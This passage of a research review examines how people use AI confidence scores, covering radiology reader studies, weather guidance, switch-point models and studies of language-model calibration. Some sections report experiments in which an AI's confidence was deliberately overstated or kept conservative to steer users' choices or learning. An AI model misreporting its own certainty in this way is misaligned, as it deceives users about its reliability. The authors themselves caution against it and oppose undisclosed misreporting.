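Sensitivity is the share of sick patients she diagnoses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients she wrongly diagnoses. Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, and z is its inverse, so z(84%) is 1.

Suppose a radiologist starts with a d′ of 2 and a threshold 1.5 units above the center for healthy patients. She could raise her sensitivity by the same amount in two ways.

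| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| With a lower threshold | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| With better discrimination | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.96 |

A study that reported only sensitivity would show the same gain in both cases. Percent correct can make her look worse even when her ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones hasn't changed. If 15% of patients are sick, lowering the threshold reduces her percent correct from 90% to 84%. The lower threshold may still be the better choice if missing a disease does far more harm than a false alarm.

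Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, express this choice as a rule similar to the one in the cost-loss model. A radiologist should recommend treatment or follow-up when the odds of disease exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. They estimate from the choices of the radiologists in their study that this ratio was typically about one half, which means acting on any probability of disease above about 33%.

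An AI system could change a radiologist's decisions without improving her discrimination. It might lower her threshold for diagnosing disease by making a miss seem worse, perhaps because the computer's warning would be on file. Or it might raise all of her probabilities, which would change her calibration and have the same effect on her decisions. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need to collect her probabilities as well as her yes-or-no diagnoses.

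Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell which component improved. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) uses hospital records to follow nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced an AI system that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the system's positive findings, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned which findings to believe, or they may have lowered their threshold for accepting anything the system flagged. Agreement with the AI would rise in either case, and patient mortality did not change.

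When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI system did not detect, radiologists and the system both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Many of the original diagnoses may have been false alarms, although treatment could have cleared some of the clots before the follow-up scan.

A small change in percent correct is equally hard to interpret. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, radiologists named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 240 imaging studies. The correct diagnosis was among them 75.4% of the time without AI and 78.3% with it, a difference that could be chance. All the radiologists worked without AI first, so practice may have contributed to the difference.

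### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment that avoids some of these problems, because 227 professional radiologists gave probabilities as well as recommendations. They read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals, with or without an AI system's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. Of the radiologists, 159 read X-rays of 60 different patients in blocks, one for each of the four conditions, in random order. Another 33 read the X-rays of 60 patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The other 35 read X-rays of 50 patients, first without AI and then with it.

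Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the opinions of five chest specialists. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%. Calibration and discrimination here mean agreement with these specialists, who could be wrong. The main results concern two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the central chest.

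The AI system had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its probabilities with a radiologist's would have raised the AUC to 0.88. With the AI's help, the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their answers came no closer to the experts'. Clinical history, which the AI system had not seen, reduced their error by 4%.

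The average combines gains and losses. AI help improved the radiologists' answers when the system gave a probability near zero and made them worse when it gave an intermediate one. Answers also improved among radiologists who had been unsure and got worse among those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

"Error" here is the absolute difference between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict. This is not a proper score, because radiologists can do better on it by exaggerating their confidence. AI advice that made them suitably cautious could therefore look harmful. But that can't be the whole explanation, because intermediate AI probabilities also led to more wrong recommendations.

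Agarwal and colleagues checked whether miscalibrated radiologists could explain the pattern. They recalibrated everyone's probabilities to match the experts' verdicts, once with a separate curve for each radiologist and finding and once with a single curve for all, and the pattern remained. This corrects for each radiologist's usual tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. But because each curve was the same for answers with and without AI, it left in any change in calibration that the AI caused. Fitting separate curves for the two conditions or comparing their AUCs would isolate discrimination.

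The AI system may well have harmed calibration. In the design with 159 radiologists, the radiologists' probabilities averaged 21% and the system's about 31%, while the experts judged only about 15% of cases positive. Part of the difference arises because an average expert opinion of 40% counts as a "no". But a radiologist whose probabilities are already too high usually won't improve her calibration by moving toward the system's higher ones, even if it ranks patients better than she does.

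### Signs of better discrimination

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, analyzed 140 radiologists from the same project, this time on 15 findings, and measured AUC with and without AI. They sorted their data into five bands by the radiologists' AUC without AI. In the top three bands, AI raised AUC by 0.065, 0.022 and 0.033, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. In the bottom two, the estimated changes were −0.073 and 0.057, with intervals too wide to show whether AI helped.

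Absolute error improved by less than a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale, well within the range of chance. Yu and colleagues call absolute error "calibration performance", but it also reflects discrimination. If discrimination improved and absolute error did not, the AI may have worsened calibration enough to cancel the gain.

This is the best evidence here that AI help improves discrimination, but the analysis pooled 15 findings, some much rarer than others. The experts judged the two broad findings present in about 15% of cases, compared with an average of about 4% across all findings with an AI prediction. As with the two islands, radiologists could raise their pooled AUC just by learning from the AI which findings are rare, without getting better at deciding which of two patients has a collapsed lung.

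The yes-or-no results also suggest some improvement in discrimination. Averaged over the findings, AI help raised individual radiologists' sensitivity by between 1.9 and 11.8 percentage points. It changed their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear, by between −4.0 and +3.1 points. A lower threshold could explain the results where specificity fell, but it can't raise both measures, so radiologists who improved on both must have discriminated better, unless the gains were due to chance.

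Small losses of specificity matter when disease is rare. In 1,000 readings that include 43 positive cases, raising sensitivity by 5 percentage points finds about two more cases, while lowering specificity by 1 percentage point adds about ten false alarms.

The radiologists' error fell by 2.7 points when the AI's probability was 20 to 40 points below the experts', and rose by 2.9 points when it was 20 to 40 points above. The AI's underestimates may have improved calibration by offsetting the radiologists' own tendency to overestimate. But the cases in these groups also differed in other ways, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mental process from the pattern.

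Agarwal and colleagues found no reliable sign that weaker radiologists benefited more from AI help. When they measured skill and improvement on the same patients, the radiologists with the largest errors appeared to improve most, partly because bad luck that inflates errors once tends not to repeat. The link disappeared when they used different patients for the two measurements. Years of experience did not predict the benefit either, but how well radiologists judge their own accuracy might. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin 2026) for the finding that radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more.

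Other kinds of scan may give different results. A meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, found no significant improvement in any outcome when radiologists had AI help, whether they were junior or senior.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Why did the radiologists fail to gain more from a system that was better than most of them? Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how they combined its probability with their own:

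log odds with AI = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × own log odds

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction changes the odds of disease. The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists gave the AI too little influence compared with their own opinion. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist estimates a 20% chance that a particular patient has it, while the AI estimates 40%. Taken at face value, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds by 3.8. If the radiologist treated it as independent evidence and gave it full weight, she would go from 20% to 49%. With the estimated weights, she goes to 29%. But the AI's estimate may have been based on the same faint shadow she had already considered, in which case even 29% is too high.

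On average, when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates, whereas the best combination of the AI's probability and their own judgment would have lowered them. Some of the lost benefit was in discrimination, because a fixed recalibration of their final answers couldn't fully correct this error. The right correction depends on what each radiologist thought before seeing the AI's probability.

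A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight would still do better with it than without it, provided she allowed for the overlap between its information and her own and weighed her own opinion correctly. Ignoring the overlap can make her do worse than she would without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given how radiologists behaved, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its answer.

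### What weather forecasters add to a computer's forecast

Weather forecasters have worked with computer advice for much longer. The US National Weather Service has used "model output statistics" since the 1970s. These formulas turn the output of a physical model of the atmosphere into a local forecast, such as a chance of rain. A forecaster can look at this guidance and then issue a different number.

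Murphy and Winkler reported well-calibrated rain probabilities, but forecasters who see calibrated guidance can be calibrated just by repeating it. To find out what the forecasters add, an evaluator has to score the guidance and the final forecasts for the same days and split both scores into calibration and discrimination.

Loveday and colleagues' study of Australian thunderstorm forecasts comes close to such a test. The meteorologists' edits mainly improved calibration, the component that a fixed rule could also have improved.

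Forecasters could improve discrimination if they had information the model lacked, such as radar observations made since it last ran. Radiologists had such an advantage in the patient's clinical history. But beating one model's guidance doesn't prove that a forecaster has extra information, because averaging several models can also improve on it. *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts* notes that averages of guidance from two or more models have done well against people in forecasting contests. The average is therefore a fairer benchmark than any single model for judging what a forecaster contributes.

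## When does an AI's stated confidence help a person decide?

Many AI systems give a confidence with each answer, such as "benign, 85% sure". A person with her own answer must then choose between the two. If the AI's confidence is calibrated, she can compare it directly with her own chance of being right. If the confidence has metacognitive sensitivity, it tends to be higher when the AI is right, so she can use it to tell which of the AI's answers to doubt.

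Carla, the hypothetical forecaster who was always 90% confident and right nine times in ten, was calibrated but had no metacognitive sensitivity. An AI could also have metacognitive sensitivity without being calibrated. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right, with 99% confidence in its right answers and 95% in its wrong ones. A user who took these numbers at face value would accept all 20 mistakes, while one who had noticed the pattern would catch them all. AUC, when computed on right and wrong answers instead of events and non-events, is 0.5 for Carla and 1 for this AI.

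### When to follow the AI

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, model a person who answers a question and then sees an AI's answer and confidence. She does best to follow the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than she is. Higher confidence means a higher chance of being right, so she only needs to know the switch-point, the confidence level at which the AI is exactly as likely to be right as she is. She follows the AI when its confidence is above the switch-point and keeps her own answer otherwise.

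The model borrows its assumptions from signal detection theory. On the log-odds scale, the AI's confidence follows one normal curve for right answers and another, with the same spread, for wrong answers. The distance between their centers, in units of that spread, is d, and the AUC is Φ(d/√2), as with the radiologist's d′. If the person is right with probability c and the AI with probability θ, then

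combined accuracy = c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do.

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time, and the AI is 75% accurate with an AUC of 0.80. Then d is 1.19 and r is (0.85 − 1.10)/1.19 − 0.60, or −0.81. On 1,000 questions:

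1. The AI gets 750 right and 250 wrong.
2. Below the switch-point are 21% of its right answers (158) and 65% of its wrong ones (162).
3. The person answers those 320 questions herself and gets 70% of them right, or 224.
4. She accepts the AI's answer on the other 680, of which 592 are right.

In total, she gets 816 answers right, or 81.6%. She would do worse with a more accurate AI that is right 80% of the time but has an AUC of only 0.55. She would get only 80.0% right, because that AI's confidence is so uninformative that she should overrule it on only about one question in 1,000.

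| Combined accuracy of a person who is right 70% of the time | AI 75% accurate | AI 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| AUC 0.55 | 75.1% | 80.0% |
| AUC 0.80 | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| AUC 0.90 | 85.3% | 87.5% |

Someone who can only guess should nearly always follow the AI, so she gains almost nothing from sensitivity and does best with the most accurate AI.

The most demanding assumption is that the person knows the right switch-point. If the 75% accurate AI is calibrated, the switch-point is 70%, her own accuracy. But if she distrusts computers and follows the AI only when its stated confidence is at least 88%, her accuracy drops to 78.1%. If she trusts it too much and follows it whenever its confidence is at least 42%, she gets 78.9%. In both cases she would do better by always following the 80% accurate AI. Sensitivity determines how much she can gain, and calibration makes it easier to find the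 switch-point that achieves that gain.

The formula also assumes that she is right 70% of the time even on questions where the AI is unsure, but people and AI systems may find the same questions hard. If she were right on only 60% of those 320 questions, her overall accuracy would be 78.4%. With this switch-point, the more accurate AI is the better choice if she gets fewer than 65% of those questions right.

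### Counting colored dots

Li and Steyvers tested the model on 110 people. In each of 100 rounds, participants watched dots in four colors move down a screen for three seconds and picked the most common color. That color had 150 dots, and the others had 100 each. Participants rated their confidence, saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could then revise their own. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five artificial assistants.

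The last column of the table shows the formula's result if everyone in a group has that group's average unaided accuracy on every round.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

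Among the assistants that were 66% accurate, greater sensitivity led to better decisions. The assistant that was 55% accurate but had an AUC of 0.99 helped people more than the three that were more accurate but had lower AUCs. Its users started out slightly better than most, but the difference remained significant when Li and Steyvers controlled for whether each first answer was right.

People came within about four percentage points of the formula in every group, so they must have used the confidence fairly well. This was easier than usual because participants saw the correct answer after every round and could learn what the AI's numbers meant. A doctor may not find out for months, or ever, whether a diagnosis was right. The experiment also didn't vary calibration separately from sensitivity, so it can't show how much harm poor calibration does.

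### How language models compare on the two properties

Real language models fall far short of an AUC of 0.99. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that most AUCs on realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper argues that earlier work emphasized calibration and neglected how well confidence scores separate a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. In one of its examples, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut a model's error rate from 25% to 5% also discards more than half of its correct answers.

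Bhattacharyya and colleagues, whose study of twelve models appeared earlier, also split the Brier score of the models' confidence ratings. These are the results for five of the models on difficult tasks, such as advanced science questions and competitive programming.

| Model | Answers correct | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| GPT 5.2 mini | 38.5% | 0.150 | 0.043 |
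| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | 0.117 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.6% | 0.248 | 0.011 |

Claude and GPT had almost the same resolution, but GPT's calibration error was three times Claude's. A fixed adjustment could remove most of that difference. DeepSeek and Gemini were about equally miscalibrated, but DeepSeek's confidence had more than three times the resolution of Gemini's, and no fixed adjustment could remove that difference. On easier tasks, Gemini's confidence had a calibration error of 0.010 and a resolution that rounded to 0.000, much like Carla's.

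Gemini's output contained some sign of which answers were wrong, even though its resolution was poor. When the researchers used its rating of how much effort a difficult task had taken, resolution rose from 0.012 to 0.052 and calibration error fell from 0.117 to 0.010. Across the models, effort was the best single predictor of failure more often than confidence was. The calibration errors depend partly on how the researchers converted ratings into probabilities, since a confidence rating of 9 out of 10 isn't necessarily a claim to be right 90% of the time.

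Newer models are still overconfident. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on questions that combine images and text, and found that every model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy. The gap was 10 percentage points for the best calibrated model, Claude Sonnet 5, and nearly 60 for the worst. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and reports that newer models are not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. But it judges calibration by the Brier score, which also rewards discrimination, so its ranking doesn't measure either one separately.

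### What readers infer from an AI's wording

Chatbots usually answer in sentences without giving a probability, so readers have to guess from the wording how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these guesses with the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

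The study had 301 participants. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers chose questions that covered the range of model confidence fairly evenly, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

| Model | AUC of the model's internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
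| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were right, but the ordinary explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. They also found a calibration gap. Readers' estimates had a much larger expected calibration error than the models' internal confidence, mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

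Another experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers' estimates were lowest after "I am not sure", higher after "I am somewhat sure", and highest after "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but they did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and the model's stated confidence, a difference that could be chance. Steyvers and colleagues suggest training on human preferences as one possible cause of the models' overconfident wording, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers.

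Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's internal confidence, but no participant used a chatbot whose wording always matched. Participants saw confident and doubtful wording regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers afterward kept only the estimates for which the two agreed. People who knew the wording was reliable might rely on it more, which could narrow the gaps further.

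Matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right only 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. Li and Steyvers's formula implies roughly this result for people who know little about a subject. For example, someone who would get 35% right alone and uses a model that is 52% accurate would reach only about 55%, even if she could see the model's internal confidence, with an AUC of 0.75. She could better judge which answers to doubt, but she would still need a better source to consult.

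### Can overstated confidence help?

Li and Steyvers cite several studies in which people made better decisions with better-calibrated AI. But Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, improved people's decisions by deliberately overstating an AI's confidence. Participants judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, and whether someone's income was above a set level. They answered on a sliding scale, saw the advice, and could then change their answer. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated before it was overstated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

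People adjusted their answers only about half the time. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, but the accuracy of people who saw it rose only from 64% to 76%. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a statistical model of how people responded to advice and used it to find the confidence display that should lead to the best final answers. The resulting display moved every confidence away from 50%, so even low-confidence advice appeared fairly certain. This didn't change which answer the AI recommended or the order of its confidences, so the AI's accuracy and sensitivity stayed the same.

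New participants then saw either the original confidence or the inflated one, assigned at random. In the United States, the inflated version improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a British repeat of two of the tasks, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the paintings and 1.7 on the cities.

The two sets of findings are compatible because the effect of inflated confidence depends on the switch-point people actually use. The person in the earlier example, who is right 70% of the time and follows the 75% accurate AI only when it is at least 88% sure, is right 78.1% of the time when the AI's confidence is calibrated. If the AI inflates its confidence so that it states 88% when its real chance of being right is 70%, she unknowingly switches at the right point and her accuracy rises to 81.6%. The same inflation would lower the accuracy of someone who takes confidence at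 face value from 81.6% to 78.9%, because she would sometimes follow the AI when it was less likely to be right than she was.

Overstated confidence therefore helps people who rely too little on an AI that is more accurate than they are, such as Vodrahalli's participants. The advice was more accurate than the average person on all four tasks, by 26 percentage points on the paintings and by 5 on the sarcastic comments. The improvement was larger on the tasks where the advice was more accurate. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they had little chance to discover that the confidence was inflated. Users who did discover it might trust the AI's numbers less, and the AI would then have to exaggerate more to have the same effect.

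Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. They did not test experts or study how people adapt over time. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* points out that the display that leads to the best decision now may not be the one that best teaches users to judge without the AI.

### When a calibrated number misleads

A user who trusts an AI's calibrated confidence can still make the wrong decision if she also has information of her own. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove that in some situations no sensible rule for using a perfectly calibrated AI gives the best decisions, where a sensible rule is one that never makes the user less willing to act when the AI's probability or her own is higher.

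Suppose a doctor rates 200 patients as having a low or high chance of a disease, and an AI gives each of them a 40% or 60% chance.

| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor rates the chance low | 22 of 80 sick (28%) | 4 of 20 sick (20%) |
| Doctor rates the chance high | 18 of 20 sick (90%) | 56 of 80 sick (70%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 sick (40%) | 60 of 100 sick (60%) |

Suppose an AI is perfectly calibrated, and the patients a doctor rates as high-risk are sick more often than the others. Among those high-risk patients, however, the ones to whom the AI assigns a lower probability are more likely to be sick. This could happen if, when the doctor and the AI both rate a patient as high-risk, it is usually because of the same ambiguous shadow on a scan. When only the doctor does, she has probably noticed a telling symptom that was not in the AI's data.

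If the treatment is worth its risks only above an 80% chance of disease, she should treat just the 20 patients whom she rates high and the AI rates at 40%. But any sensible rule for treating them would also require treating the 80 patients for whom both estimates are high.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose to fix this by recalibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. The doctor would record her rating first, and the AI would then show 90% or 70% for the patients she rated high and 28% or 20% for the others. Like the separate adjustments for different kinds of question described earlier, this can improve discrimination as well as calibration. It requires a record of the doctor's past ratings and the patients' outcomes.

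They looked for the problem in data from the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The city photographs were the only task on which people with advice had a higher AUC than the advice alone, and also the task on which the advice conflicted least with people's own confidence in this way. Four tasks that differ in many other respects are weak evidence, and the paper itself urges caution.

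Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed with an experiment on 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the whole pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The researchers controlled which cards people saw. In one group, the visible cards were skewed in the same direction as the AI's error, so when the AI's probability of red was too high for a pile, people also tended to see too many red cards. In two other groups, the cards were either a fair sample or skewed in the opposite direction.

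When their first guess was poor, people in these two groups switched to the better color at least 15 percentage points more often. The AI was equally well calibrated for all three groups, so calibration alone can't explain how useful it was. But the groups also had different evidence of their own, and advice is more helpful when it doesn't repeat the user's errors.

A fourth group tested the remedy more cleanly because it saw the same sort of misleading cards as the worst-off group, but with an AI that the researchers had recalibrated separately for different levels of participants' confidence. Its members' final choice was the better color about 2 percentage points more often than the worst-off group's. The evidence for this improvement was strong when their first guess had been good and weak when it had been poor.

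### Knowing one's own accuracy

To find the switch-point, users need to know how often they are right themselves. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested whether people who know this gain more from AI help. They showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces, half of them of people over 21, and asked for the probability that each person pictured was over 21. For half of the photographs, a randomly chosen two thirds of the participants also saw an AI's calibrated probability. The researchers told these participants that the probability was calibrated, and that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

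The study measured each person's ability and calibration using the photographs they judged without AI help. Ability was the share of faces they put on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was how close their average confidence came to their accuracy, which is a simpler test than comparing the two at every level of confidence. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average.

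AI help raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with lower ability gained more, as might be expected, since they had more to learn from the AI. Among people of equal ability, those with better calibration gained more. Calibration one standard deviation better added 1.4 points to the gain, about a fifth of the average benefit. By these estimates, someone with low ability who knows it (one standard deviation below average in ability and one above in calibration) gains nearly 10 points, while someone with high ability and poor calibration gains less than 3. Caplin and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured ability by AUC.

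Overconfidence raises the switch-point, so people sometimes overrule the AI when they should follow it. Someone who is right 65% of the time but feels 76% sure will overrule a calibrated AI that reports 70% confidence, even though the AI is more likely to be right. Caplin and colleagues found that more confident people did relatively worse on photographs the AI got right, and less confident people did relatively worse on those it got wrong. Only about 6% of people working alone were as accurate as the AI, yet 68% of those who had its help did worse than if they had copied its answer every time.

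Less able people also tended to be worse calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain from the AI used it badly. AI help narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have shrunk to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. That estimate holds only if training people to be better calibrated would make them use AI as well as people who are already well calibrated. The experiment randomized access to AI but not calibration, so well-calibrated people may differ in other ways that help them use advice. However, controlling for scores on a short intelligence test hardly changed the result.

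## Does working with AI improve people's unaided judgment and knowledge of their own limits?

Caplin and colleagues found that better-calibrated people gain more from AI help, so it would be useful if working with an AI also improved people's calibration. It might instead make their calibration worse, or weaken skills they need when the AI is unavailable. To find out, researchers have to test people without the AI after they have worked with it. Few experiments do this, and those that assess how well people know their own limits often use similar names for different measures.

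### One classifier, three displays

The most direct test is the November 2026 experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. Its 300 participants were paid online workers in the United States, whom the researchers expected to be novices at the task. For each image of a white blood cell, participants gave the probability that the cell was a blast (an immature cell, too many of which are evidence of cancer). Half of the cells were blasts.

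After studying 40 labeled examples, participants went through three phases:

1. In training, they judged 100 cells and saw each cell's true type after answering.
2. In practice, they judged 100 cells and saw an AI's prediction after each answer instead of the truth.
3. In the test, they gave 180 judgments with no AI and no feedback. A better Brier score gave them a higher chance of a $4 bonus.

The AI was an image classifier with about 94% accuracy, which the researchers disclosed to participants. They assigned 100 people to each of three displays. The conservative display gave the classifier's original probabilities. The classifier had learned to predict the combined judgment of skilled human annotators, so its probabilities reflected human levels of certainty and were much too cautious for its accuracy. For the calibrated display, the researchers corrected the probabilities with a rule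 similar to Platt scaling. This reduced the calibration error from 0.036 to 0.005, and more than 80% of the corrected probabilities were at most 10% or at least 90%. The third display gave only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

| | Conservative display | Calibrated display | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error in training | 0.063 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Change by the test | −0.020 | about +0.006 | about +0.001 |
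| Resolution in training | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| Change by the test | +0.010 | about +0.002 | about +0.004 |
| Percent correct in training | 70.3% | 69.2% | 67.3% |
| Change by the test | +3.8 points | +3.0 points | +2.6 points |

Only the people who saw the conservative probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell by 0.020 (95% interval 0.011 to 0.030) to 0.041. The fall and the final error were estimated separately, so their sum only approximates the starting error. The fall was clearly larger than the change in either of the other groups. Percent correct rose by a similar amount in all three groups.

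The novices' judgments were far too extreme at first. In training, almost half were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. The researchers' fitted curves imply that when people in the conservative group said 90% during training, only about two thirds of the cells were blasts. In the test, about 77% were, and fewer than 40% of the group's judgments fell in those extreme ranges. Their Brier score in training, calculated from its components, was about 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. It improved to about 0.22 in the test.

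Chance explains very little of this improvement. The researchers used five bins and counted only first judgments of new cells, which left 100 judgments per person in training and 120 in the test. By the earlier formula, a perfectly calibrated person would show an error of about 0.010 in training and 0.008 in the test, so the larger number of judgments accounts for only about a tenth of the improvement. The larger number also affected all three groups equally.

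The experiment had no group that practiced without AI, so it can only compare the three displays with one another. Calibration hardly changed in the labels-only group, which suggests that practice alone has little effect on it.

### Did people learn which cells are hard?

The people who saw the conservative probabilities could have improved either by becoming more cautious about every cell or by learning which cells are hard to classify and becoming more cautious about those. Learning which cells are hard would be more valuable, because it improves discrimination as well as calibration.

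Suppose a novice named Dana gives each of 100 cells a 90% chance of being a blast, and 70 of them are. She gives each of another 100 cells a 10% chance, and 30 of them are blasts. Half of the cells in each set are hard, and her guesses about those are no better than chance. Her estimates are too extreme, and she could correct this by moving all of them toward the middle or by saying 50% for only the hard cells.

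| | Judgments | Calibration error | Resolution | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana at first | 10%, 90% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 70% |
| More cautious about every cell | 30%, 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 70% |
| More cautious about hard cells | 10%, 50%, 90% | 0 | 0.08 | 70% |

Unlike percent correct, resolution can distinguish these two kinds of learning, but it depends on the choice of bins and reduces a set of probabilities to one number. The researchers therefore also recalibrated each person's judgments, separately for training and for the test, and compared how widely the recalibrated probabilities were spread.

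Recalibration cancels any uniform change in caution. It changes Dana's original judgments of 10% and 90% to 30% and 70%, the same judgments she gives after becoming more cautious about every cell. If she has instead learned which cells are hard, her recalibrated judgments are 10%, 50% and 90%. These are more spread out and more informative in Blackwell's sense, meaning they are at least as good for every decision.

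The recalibrated judgments were only slightly more spread out in the test than in training, and the change looked about the same in all three groups. Participants who saw only labels had no information about which cells were difficult for the classifier, yet they gained as much as those who saw probabilities. The researchers conclude that people in the conservative group learned a general level of certainty from the AI but did not learn which cells warranted more certainty.

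That is the most likely reading, but the evidence for it is not strong. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison of spreads and made it by eye from curves on a graph, without a statistical test. Resolution rose by 0.010 in the conservative group (interval 0.004 to 0.017). This rise was not clearly larger than in the other groups, but the interval for its advantage over the calibrated group runs from −0.001 to 0.017. The data are therefore compatible with anything from no extra gain in discrimination to one almost as large as the gain in calibration.

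### Probabilities for the decision and for the learner

To be well calibrated, an AI that is right 94% of the time has to be nearly certain about most cells, which is more certainty than a novice who is right 70% of the time should have. The conservative probabilities probably helped because they were closer to the certainty that the novices' own skill justified. The probabilities that most accurately describe an AI's reliability may therefore be a poor example for learners.

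The problem should get worse as AI systems become more accurate. A perfect and perfectly calibrated classifier would assign every cell a probability of 0% or 100%, which is the same as showing the learner the right answer. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which that kind of feedback did not improve calibration.

Conservative probabilities can be a disadvantage, though, while the AI is still available. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and found that well-calibrated confidence scores from an AI improved their accuracy by 20%. Vodrahalli and colleagues got better decisions by overstating an AI's confidence, whereas conservative probabilities helped the novices here. A hospital might therefore want one display of the AI's confidence for diagnosing patients and another for training staff.

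A conservative display would also be the wrong choice for learners who already hedge too much, because they might copy it and become worse calibrated. The researchers suggest adapting the AI's certainty to each person's current ability, but they have not tested this.

They also say the results do not justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty. In their view, the calibrated probability should remain available and accurately disclosed, and any altered display should be explicit, limited to a specific purpose, and subject to governance.

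The experiment did not compare disclosed and undisclosed versions of the altered display, so it is unclear whether the display would still work if learners knew about the alteration. A learner who knows that a displayed 75% means 95% may correct for the difference and no longer learn caution from it. An interface might avoid this problem by presenting the number as an estimate of how sure a skilled person would be. That description would be truthful because the classifier's original output was a prediction of what skilled annotators would conclude.

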